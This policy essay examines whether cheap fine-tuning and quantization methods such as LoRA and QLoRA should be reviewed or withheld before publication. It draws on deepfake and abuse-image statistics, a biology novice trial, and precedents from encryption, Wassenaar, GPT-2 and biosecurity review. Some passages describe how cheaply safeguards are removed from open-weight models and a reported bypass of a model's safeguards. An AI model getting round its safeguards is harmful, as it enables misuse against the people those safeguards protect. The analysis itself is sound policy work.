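Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found gaps in six. In two preliminary assessments of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use similar tools with better access to the systems. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake intimate images, because someone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and share it with people who lack the skill to make one. Their judgment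 on software flaws dates from early 2024, and models have become far better at hacking since.

For a method, the comparison has to change, since the model is public either way. An assessor needs to know how much harm people do with the method, how much they would do by modifying the model some other way, and how much they would do without modifying a model at all, for example with photo-editing software:

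marginal harm = harm with the method − harm without it

How much harm a method adds depends on what people would have done without it. In an invented example, 1,000 people use a new method to make fake nudes. Without it, 600 would have used an older method, 250 would have gone to a nudification site, and 150 would have given up. The new method then adds the harm those 150 people do, plus any extra harm the other 850 do because it is quicker or more convincing than their alternatives. Even an investigator who has counted all 1,000 users can only guess how many would otherwise have given up.

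Marginal harm also depends on what is already public. An assessor in 2023 would have compared QLoRA with LoRA, which had already achieved most of the memory reduction. Judged this way, each method in a series can look minor, even if together they let anyone with a gaming computer modify a model. Wallace and colleagues worried about the same problem with a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last.

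Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen risks. Both limitations are more serious for a method such as LoRA, which has far more uses than any single model.

### Removing safeguards

Someone who wants to misuse a model can either remove its safeguards, so that it does things it could already do but refused to, or add an ability it lacked. Researchers have found that removing safeguards from open-weight models is generally cheap.

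This weakens the case for reviewing new methods, because there is little cost left to cut. A method that cuts computing costs by 90% saves $90 on a $100 job and $9 on a $10 job, and neither sum is likely to decide whether someone attempts a serious crime.

Most misusers don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because once one person publishes a version without them, everyone else can download it. Hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss already exist. Using an open-weight model is also cheap. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models try to break into simulated company networks, processing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. The models' refusals barely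 interfered with the tests.

Something other than the cost of computing may therefore be what prevents misuse. Most people who could remove a model's safeguards don't want to hurt anyone. Those who do may fear arrest, lack the other skills the crime requires, or find that the model isn't good enough. Chan and colleagues could still be right that lower costs would lead some groups to attack, but a saving of a few dollars would lead very few to do so.

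The largest models are a partial exception. Few people own hardware that can fine-tune a model with a trillion weights, so a method that needed much less memory would let many more people remove the model's safeguards. But only one person needs to remove them and share the result, and someone with the money to rent a server can already do that. A better method might only make an unprotected version appear sooner. Cheaper methods would matter more if developers came to rely on defenses that work by making safeguards expensive to remove.

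### Downloadable deepfake generators

Fake images of real people provide the best evidence that cheap modification leads to harm. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines image models that people had fine-tuned to depict a particular person and posted online.

The researchers first counted the models that users of Civitai, the site for sharing image models, had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, almost all meant to produce realistic pictures of a real person, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. The researchers then examined by hand a smaller set of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, which excluded models with few downloads. All were based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of open-weight image generators. About 2,000 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those targeted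 women.

Some of the targets were not famous. One "Celebrity" model reproduced the likeness of a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About one in seven of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", but very few had explicit tags such as "nude", perhaps because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people. The study therefore cannot show how many models people used to make sexual images.

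Making such a model seems to take little effort. Many creators said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and one online tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Hawkins and colleagues did not test these figures.

### How much of this is due to LoRA

LoRA tags appeared on 80% of the celebrity models, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that efficient fine-tuning appears to be the main cause of the rise. Their study shows that LoRA is the usual tool for making these models, but it has no comparison case to show what people would have done without LoRA. LoRA is also the usual tool for harmless work, so it would probably be common among deepfake models even if it had not increased their number.

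Some of the harm would have happened without LoRA. The other 6,890 celebrity models had no LoRA tag, though some of their creators may have left it off. In 2020, a year before the LoRA paper, researchers described a Telegram bot that people had used to make more than 100,000 sexualized images of women, as Kapoor and colleagues note. The number of new celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month the Flux model came out. LoRA was three years old by then, so Flux explains the jump better than LoRA does.

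How much LoRA mattered also depends on the model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, has about 1 billion weights. Full fine-tuning takes about twelve bytes of memory per weight, so it needs about 12 GB plus activations, which fits on a 24 GB gaming card. People could have fine-tuned it at home to make deepfakes without LoRA. Flux has 12 billion weights, so full fine-tuning takes about 144 GB, which requires two data-center GPUs.

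Renting two such GPUs cost about $3.60 an hour at the early 2024 price that Kapoor and colleagues cite, so each model would cost $18 if a run took five hours. Someone obsessed with one woman might well pay that. But one Civitai user posted 975 celebrity models, which would cost about $17,600 to make, and tips for all the celebrity models on the site came to only about $1,500. Hobbyists who earn almost nothing from their models are probably much more sensitive to cost than a group planning an attack.

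LoRA may have contributed more to harm by making models easy to share than by making them cheaper to train. A fully fine-tuned copy of Flux takes up 24 GB, while a LoRA adapter is a small file. The celebrity models averaged more than 400 downloads each, so nearly everyone who used one had not trained a model themselves. A reviewer who looked only at the cost of training would miss this effect.

### Child abuse images

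The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) also blames LoRA for "driving the rapid proliferation" of AI-generated child abuse images. In December 2025, the charity's analysts found 202 fine-tuned models on a single dark-web forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims. According to the report, 20 to 30 images and 15 minutes can be enough to train an adapter. These figures are close enough to those in the Oxford study that both sets may come from the same source.

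The IWF's totals do not separate fine-tuned models from other tools. Its analysts found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. LoRA was widely available in both years, so its invention can't explain a 265-fold increase. The analysts say video generation improved greatly over the same period, which is a likelier cause. The IWF also found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The true numbers may be higher, because analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this.

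Offenders' own discussions are better evidence that cheap methods matter. The IWF reports that some dark-web forums ban members who try to make abuse images with cloud services such as Grok, because the company running the service could help police trace them. The same fear would presumably deter offenders from renting GPUs, so a method that works on a home computer reduces their chance of arrest as well as the cost. Chan and colleagues treated the probability that a state identifies an attacker as nearly fixed, so their argument may understate the effect of cheap methods on this crime.

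Offenders also increasingly have tools that need no fine-tuning, such as nudification apps, which require only an ordinary picture. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) describes a rise in reports from young people whose pictures someone had turned into sexual images, though it counts AI together with other digital editing. As such apps improve, LoRA's marginal contribution could shrink even as total harm grows.

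### Adding dangerous abilities

It is easy to train an image model to reproduce someone's face. The training data is often on the victim's social media page, anyone can see whether the result is a good likeness, and the picture itself is harmful. Someone who wants a language model to help with a biological weapon has none of these advantages.

Finding suitable data is probably the first obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to restore filtered knowledge can cost under $100, so most of the difficulty is in finding the data, and LoRA does not help with that.

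The attacker also needs expertise. Libraries such as PEFT can make up for a lack of programming skill, but someone who can't tell good laboratory advice from bad won't know whether fine-tuning has worked. Even money and skill may not be enough, since OpenAI's researchers had plenty of both and their modified gpt-oss still did no better than o3 in biology overall. Cheaper computing would not have changed that result much.

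Cheap methods could still help with trial and error. A small group with some data and expertise could try many training recipes for what one used to cost, then keep the best. Legitimate researchers work this way, and an attacker could too. It is unknown how much this would help someone trying to build a weapon.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model's advice is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners do real laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as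 well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some dangerous requests.

Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they worked with is not known to cause disease. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

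| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What outside experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main result could easily be chance, but AI may have helped with smaller steps. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Its lead in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, narrowly missed statistical significance, and those who succeeded at it did so about six days sooner on average than in the other group. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the stage. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4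 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between.

Participants' conversations with the models suggest why AI did not help more. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. Fine-tuning on good laboratory data might correct some of a model's errors, but it would not improve the user's manual skills.

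The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or run a whole project. Participants used models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

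The trial is only indirect evidence about enabling methods, because nobody in it used a fine-tuned model. It suggests that in 2025 most novices with a cooperative model still lacked practical skill, which cheaper computing does not supply. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have that skill and could judge whether a fine-tuned model's advice was sound.

### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

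The harm people can do by modifying open-weight models also depends on how capable those models are. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI made the estimate by finding older closed models that performed about as well as new open-weight ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and the simulated networks had no defenders. The results apply only to hacking. For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to eight months, based on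 external data.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, in mid-July. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a joint British and American evaluation found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest frontier models.

Such a short lag suggests that people who misuse AI gain more from new models than from new ways to modify old ones. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June 2026 got hacking abilities that only the best closed models had a few months earlier, without training anything. By contrast, gpt-oss barely improved when OpenAI gave it extra training in hacking. If that result is typical, an attacker would do better to wait for the next open-weight release than to fine-tune the current one.

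Supporters of review can reply that AISI did little to optimize the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Methods that get better performance from the same weights could narrow the gap further. That is a reason to watch for such methods, but LoRA and quantization mainly reduce cost.

Removing safeguards will matter more as open-weight models improve, because it will give people access to more dangerous abilities. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not know whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. If they do, people will be able to remove their safeguards with methods that are already public, and reviewing new methods could at most stop the cost of removal from falling further.

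## Would holding back a method slow its spread?

Even when a new method would add to the harm people do, holding it back helps only until someone else publishes it. Suppose a reviewer holds a method for a time H, and another group would need a time R to publish the same thing or a close substitute. The reviewer then gains

delay = H or R, whichever is shorter

and less than that if someone leaks the method. The reviewer can choose H but not R. For recent enabling methods, R seems to have been weeks or months. The evidence is indirect, because once a method is public nobody has a reason to invent it again.

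### Rival versions of LoRA and QLoRA

Machine learning researchers usually post a paper online soon after they finish it, so posting dates are a fair guide to when each group had a working method. LoRA appeared on June 17, 2021. Compacter, which also builds small adapters from low-rank matrices, had appeared nine days earlier, and BitFit, which freezes a model except for its bias terms (constants added after a multiplication), appeared the day after LoRA. The three are not interchangeable, but all save memory mainly by leaving the original weights frozen. Researchers at Google had already done this in February 2019, when they added small trainable layers to a frozen model.

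Other ideas also occurred to several groups at about the same time. The methods that Chan and colleagues list include four that groups at Stanford, Tsinghua, Johns Hopkins and Google published in the first four months of 2021. All four leave the model's weights unchanged and train a few vectors that the software adds to the model's input. The last two appeared four days apart, too close together for one group to have copied the other.

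Eight-bit storage is an old technique, but using it on very large language models without losing accuracy required new methods. Microsoft researchers published one, ZeroQuant, about ten weeks before Dettmers and others published another, LLM.int8(). Two groups then reached four bits within a month of each other. A team at Tsinghua stored its 130-billion-parameter model, GLM-130B, at four bits, and a group in Austria and Switzerland published GPTQ, a general method for compressing finished models.

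On the day QLoRA appeared, researchers at the Korean company NAVER posted PEQA, a similar method that also freezes a model's low-bit weights but trains their scaling factors instead of an adapter. Hobbyists had already put free code on GitHub by April 2023 for training LoRA adapters on a 4-bit LLaMA, and volunteers had done the same with an 8-bit version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by early 2022.

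| Method | Posted | Close rival from another group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | June 17, 2021 | BitFit, June 18, 2021 | 1 day |
| LLM.int8() (8-bit) | August 15, 2022 | ZeroQuant, June 4, 2022 | 10 weeks |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | October 31, 2022 | GLM-130B, October 5, 2022 | under 4 weeks |
| QLoRA | May 23, 2023 | PEQA, May 23, 2023 | same day |

These gaps probably make rediscovery look faster than it is. A group that is a year behind usually drops the project or builds on the published version, so we see only the near-ties. Some of the rival methods were also worse substitutes. Almost everyone uses LoRA today and few people use BitFit, so holding back LoRA might have slowed the spread of cheap fine-tuning even with BitFit available. Holding back an early method would also delay later methods that depend on it. And simple ideas can go unnoticed for a while. LoRA came 28 months after Google's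 small trainable layers, although it required no discovery made in between.

Evidence of how long a withheld method stays hidden has to come from outside machine learning. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret, but Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published essentially the same method, now called RSA, in 1977. A colleague of Cocks found a related method in 1974, and outsiders found it two years later. Both methods, like LoRA, fit in a few lines, but hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies studied encryption in the 1970s. Many thousands of people now work on making language models cheaper, and they read the same papers, so a withheld method would probably be rediscovered sooner.

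A reasonable estimate of R is therefore a few weeks to a few months for a method that combines published parts, as QLoRA does. For a more original idea, it might be a year or two.

Usable tools can lag well behind papers. Hugging Face launched its PEFT library, which supports LoRA, in February 2023, 20 months after the LoRA paper. But the lag seems to depend more on demand than on difficulty. One programmer, Simo Ryu, adapted LoRA to the image generator Stable Diffusion in December 2022, less than four months after that model's release.

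### The 12-year calculation

Much longer delays appear in the debate, but they concern models. Chan and colleagues considered the objection that cheap fine-tuning hardly matters, because training a capable model from scratch will soon be cheap too. They took a reported cost of $100 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and assumed that it would halve every nine months. The cost reaches $1,000 after t months, where

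$100,000,000 × 0.5^(t/9) = $1,000

t = 9 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 149 months

or about 12 years. They suggest that society could use the time to develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs or strengthen liability law.

The nine-month figure comes from a study of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance fell in computer vision. Chan and colleagues apply it to language models and assume the trend continues through nearly 17 halvings. They also treat a fall in computing as an equal fall in dollar cost, which leaves out savings from cheaper hardware.

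A newer estimate comes from language models themselves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, C, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is the computing used in training, k is how much ability extra computing buys, and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from families of Llama models, whose members share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the computing needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

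e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate the cost falls from $100 million to $1,000 in just under six and a half years.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Where the figure comes from | Years from $100 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Computer vision, halving every nine months | 12.5 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 6.4 |
| 50-fold | Top of their range | 2.9 |

The bottom of Ho and colleagues' range is no improvement, which would mean the computing needed never falls. Most of this uncertainty comes from k, which they could measure in only three model families. The two older families imply that the computing needed falls fourfold or fivefold a year, which means a wait of seven or eight years. Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold yearly fall and a wait of under four years, but they trust that result less. They also assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large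 training runs. Their figure, like Chan and colleagues', counts computing and not money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that hardware gives about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. Including that shortens the wait of six and a half years to about five and a half.

Both calculations show how long a small group would have to wait before it could train a model like GPT-4 without anyone else's weights. Keeping the weights of all such models private could delay the group by that long, but the delay ends as soon as one developer publishes a comparable model, which has lately taken months. A withheld method is even less protected, because rediscovering LoRA takes a good idea and a few GPUs, so nobody has to wait for the price of a $100 million training run to fall.

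### Research by AI systems

By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two reasons to expect training methods to improve faster as a result. Work on algorithms is mostly ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early, and a better algorithm can go straight into the next training run.

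Enabling methods suit automated research particularly well because researchers can measure memory use and accuracy exactly, and a test on a small model takes only hours. An AI system could work through combinations of known techniques, such as LoRA on 4-bit weights. If such systems made this research three times as fast, a six-month head start would shrink to two months. AI systems also weaken the argument that libraries are harder to recreate than papers, since someone with a paper and a good coding model can produce much of the missing software in an afternoon.

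Faster research also helps defenders. A developer that learns of a new method a month early could use the same systems to test its models against it, so even a shorter delay might be useful.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments and companies have tried several times to hold back software. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to export it. In practice they could easily export only products with short keys, often 40 bits, which American intelligence agencies could break. The rules also covered publishing source code online, which led to the Bernstein case.

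Encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's free email encryption program, PGP, reached the internet in 1991 and was soon in use abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges. PGP's supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the US. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's looser rules once officials saw that they could not contain published mathematics. The government dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

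U.S. limits on exporting encryption cost American software companies sales and left their foreign customers with weak security. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed workstations. Web servers went on supporting the weak "export" settings after the rules ended, and 15 years later, in 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

The controls still had some effect. For much of the decade, most people abroad used mass-market software with encryption that American agencies could break. People who wanted PGP could get it, but most people never looked for it. A hold on an AI library might similarly keep a method out of the software that beginners use, even while experts share the idea. That would do more to prevent casual misuse, such as making fake nudes of a classmate, than to stop a determined group.

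### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some 40 countries on a list of military and dual-use goods that should require an export license. In December 2013 its members added to the list tools for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software", along with technology for developing it. Such software gets past a device's defenses to take data or change how the device runs. The members were mainly concerned about companies such as Italy's Hacking Team, which sold spyware to repressive governments.

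When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry this out in 2015, security researchers objected that the definitions covered much of their own work. Professionals test a company's defenses with tools that do what an attacker's tools do. A researcher who found a flaw in foreign software might have needed a license to explain it to the people who could fix it. That year HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty. Cody recounts that the opposition forced the department to withdraw its proposal.

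In December 2017, the members narrowed the control's definition of the software and exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. American rules based on the revised version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

Spyware kept spreading in the meantime. NSO Group, one of the best-known sellers, is based in Israel, which is not a member but has its own export licensing. The main gain was that governments could now stop particular companies from exporting. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general license in 2016 after a leak exposed the company's customers.

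A review of AI methods could easily repeat one of the original control's mistakes, which was to encourage researchers to publish attack techniques rather than warn foreign companies privately. Wassenaar rules do not apply to information already in the public domain, so a researcher could publish a technique freely but might need permission to describe it privately to a foreign company. If a review delayed QLoRA so that developers of open-weight models could prepare, the review's rules would have to let the inventors share the method with those developers, many of whom are abroad.

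### GPT-2

The first major test of staged release in AI began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write fairly convincing news stories. OpenAI was concerned about misuse, so at first it released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It did not release the training data, but its February paper explained how the model worked.

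Other people could therefore build their own versions of GPT-2. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Most kept their versions private, and some deliberately followed OpenAI's example. Later that month two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had planned to withhold the full-size model for nine months, and the replica appeared after six.

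The delay mostly hurt outside researchers, who could not check OpenAI's claims or study the full GPT-2 model unless they were among its partners. It gave OpenAI and those partners time to study how readily people believed the model's text and to build a detector, which recognized about 95% of the full model's output. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was probably because GPT-2 was not very useful to criminals, since no wave of abuse followed the full release either, though the delay may have prevented some misuse.

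OpenAI published the method and held back the weights, the reverse of what a review of enabling methods would do. Recreating the weights cost $50,000, and most groups that had them chose to wait before releasing them. An inventor who holds back a method can count on less delay, because rivals don't need $50,000 to find the same method and can't agree to wait if they don't know that anyone else has found it. To coordinate a delay, inventors would need somewhere to register an unpublished method in confidence, much as security researchers report flaws to a coordinating center before announcing them.

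### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes this as the first time the government had put export controls on a frontier model rather than on the chips it depends on. The order was a letter telling the company it needed a license, a procedure that Harvard Law Review explains in a blog essay. It applied to people inside the US too, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, it shut both models down for everyone.

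The letter did not explain the threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws found in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had reason to play down the danger because it was subject to the order.

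The government lifted the controls on June 30. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy officials. Cody argues that the order did little for national security because GPT-5.5, which had broadly similar abilities, remained available. In a British test, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded more often, but a foreign hacker would still have lost little by switching to GPT-5.5 for 18 days.

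Most of the burden fell on Anthropic's customers, including defenders who were using its models to find flaws in widely used software and had already found more than 10,000 serious ones. The government did gain some influence over later releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and Axios reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

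The order took effect within hours only because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. At almost the same time, Chinese companies released highly capable open-weight models, which they could not have withdrawn even if ordered to.

### Control after publication

US export law already treats published material differently from unpublished material. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a license requirement for the weights of some advanced closed models. The requirement excludes models whose weights are public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. Tech Policy Press says this is because published weights can't be contained in practice. The department is not currently enforcing the requirement, even for closed models. US export rules also generally exempt published research, so a paper like QLoRA falls outside them once it is public.

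In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that governments can still use export controls effectively at the right chokepoints. Computer chips are the usual example. Cody, who is otherwise skeptical of controls, agrees that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China, because the machines are heavy and few companies make them. Limits on open-weight models look less promising. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the US probably could not slow Chinese progress and would lead other countries to adopt Chinese models.

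Once a method that fits in a few pages has been published, few chokepoints remain. A government could still regulate the hosted services that offer it, or ask GitHub and Hugging Face to take down a particular tool, but people could still run the method on ordinary gaming hardware. Many enabling methods are designed to reduce the need for scarce chips, so they weaken the one chokepoint that has clearly worked, which is access to those chips.

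A method is easier to control before publication, because only its inventors and a few colleagues have it. But they cannot stop another group from finding it, so holding it back makes sense only if someone has a task to finish within weeks, such as testing a model's safeguards against the method before the model's weights go online. Even a short hold could have failed with QLoRA. If its inventors had waited two months in 2023, anyone who wanted to train a 4-bit model at home could have used PEQA or the hobbyists' code.

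## What reviews of dual-use biology have achieved

Biologists are less likely than AI researchers to find that a rival has published first. Making a flu virus more dangerous takes samples, a secure laboratory and usually a grant, so reviewers have had a better chance of affecting the outcome in biology than they would have had with QLoRA. The US government has had rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) since 2012, and in 2017 it added a stricter review for the most dangerous pathogen research. In seven years that review covered four projects, and officials changed or stopped all of them.

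### The Fink report and the bird flu papers

In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to make mice infertile accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. The worry was that someone might modify smallpox in the same way. Later that year, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. A National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink responded in 2004 with a report now called the Fink report.

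The committee listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern". They would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, let it infect new species, help it evade detection, or turn it into a weapon. The committee wanted university biosafety panels, which already checked genetic engineering, to review such experiments in advance, and journals to decide for themselves what to publish. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) but did not yet make reviews compulsory.

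The board's hardest case came in 2011, after two teams with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The NSABB did not see the work until the papers were finished. In December it advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. H5N1 researchers then voluntarily halted their work until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

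Officials hoped to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, but had no system for doing so. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had been published in full by the end of June. The board's original advice had delayed publication by about half a year but removed nothing important from the papers.

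By the time the NSABB read the flu papers, the viruses existed and Fouchier had described the results at a conference. A review of an enabling method would usually begin just as late, because the inventors rarely need permission to start work.

### What the rules required

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) on March 29, 2012, in the middle of the dispute. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, the policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, and agencies had to check the research they funded or conducted. If they found DURC, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, required a plan to reduce the risk. An agency that thought a plan was not enough could classify the work, withdraw the money, or ask the researchers to leave out details.

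A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other institutions the first to review their own research, on the grounds that they know it best (Federal Register, 2014). Researchers had to flag their projects, a committee at the institution assessed the risk, and the funder approved the plan for managing it.

Several laboratory accidents also happened that year. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention mistakenly sent live anthrax to another laboratory, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. In October the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

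HHS's 2017 framework allowed work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which researchers had made more transmissible or virulent, to resume case by case. A funding agency had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen for review by a panel of officials from several fields. The panel applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Its advice did not bind the agency. Disease surveillance and vaccine production were exempt.

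A 2024 policy merged these schemes. According to the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* page, Category 1 covered research that involved both a listed agent and a listed outcome, such as greater virulence. Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy took effect in May 2025, the same week President Trump ordered officials to replace it, so it has almost no record of its own.

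| Rules | Who reviewed | What triggered review | What reviewers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal funding agencies | One of 15 agents and one of seven effects | Require a risk plan, ask for redaction, classify, withdraw funding |
| 2014 | Institution's committee, then the funder | The same agents and effects | Require a risk plan, which the funder had to approve |
| 2017 | HHS panel | Likely creation, transfer or use of an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Advise the funder to pay, require changes or refuse |
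| 2024 | Institution and funder, plus a department-level panel for Category 2 | A longer list of agents, or enhanced pandemic potential | Require a risk plan, set conditions, refuse funding |
| 2026 | Institution, then one independent federal body | Any agent, one of seven outcomes, and possible serious harm to society | Advise the funder, which may not pay for prohibited work |

### Four projects in seven years

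The *Research Reviews* page from ASPR, the part of HHS that ran the panel, lists the outcome of every case under the 2017 framework. Two cases were bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 and lost funding for their riskier experiments in the 2014 pause. The panel approved both in 2018 with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks. NIH released the money in 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

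A third proposal, referred in 2019, came from a network of flu research centers. NIH funded the project except for its work on enhanced pathogens. Official accounts disagree about what the panel found. GAO reported in 2023 that the panel had found the proposal acceptable with extra precautions, whereas ASPR says the panel found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. The fourth proposal, referred in 2024, received no funding.

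The panel changed or stopped all four projects it reviewed, but NIH chose which projects to send it. Some other projects changed before reaching the panel, because researchers could remove the risky part of a proposal after a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decided that it needed the panel's review. The framework may also have deterred researchers from proposing such work at all. Nobody has counted either group, so the four cases probably understate the framework's influence.

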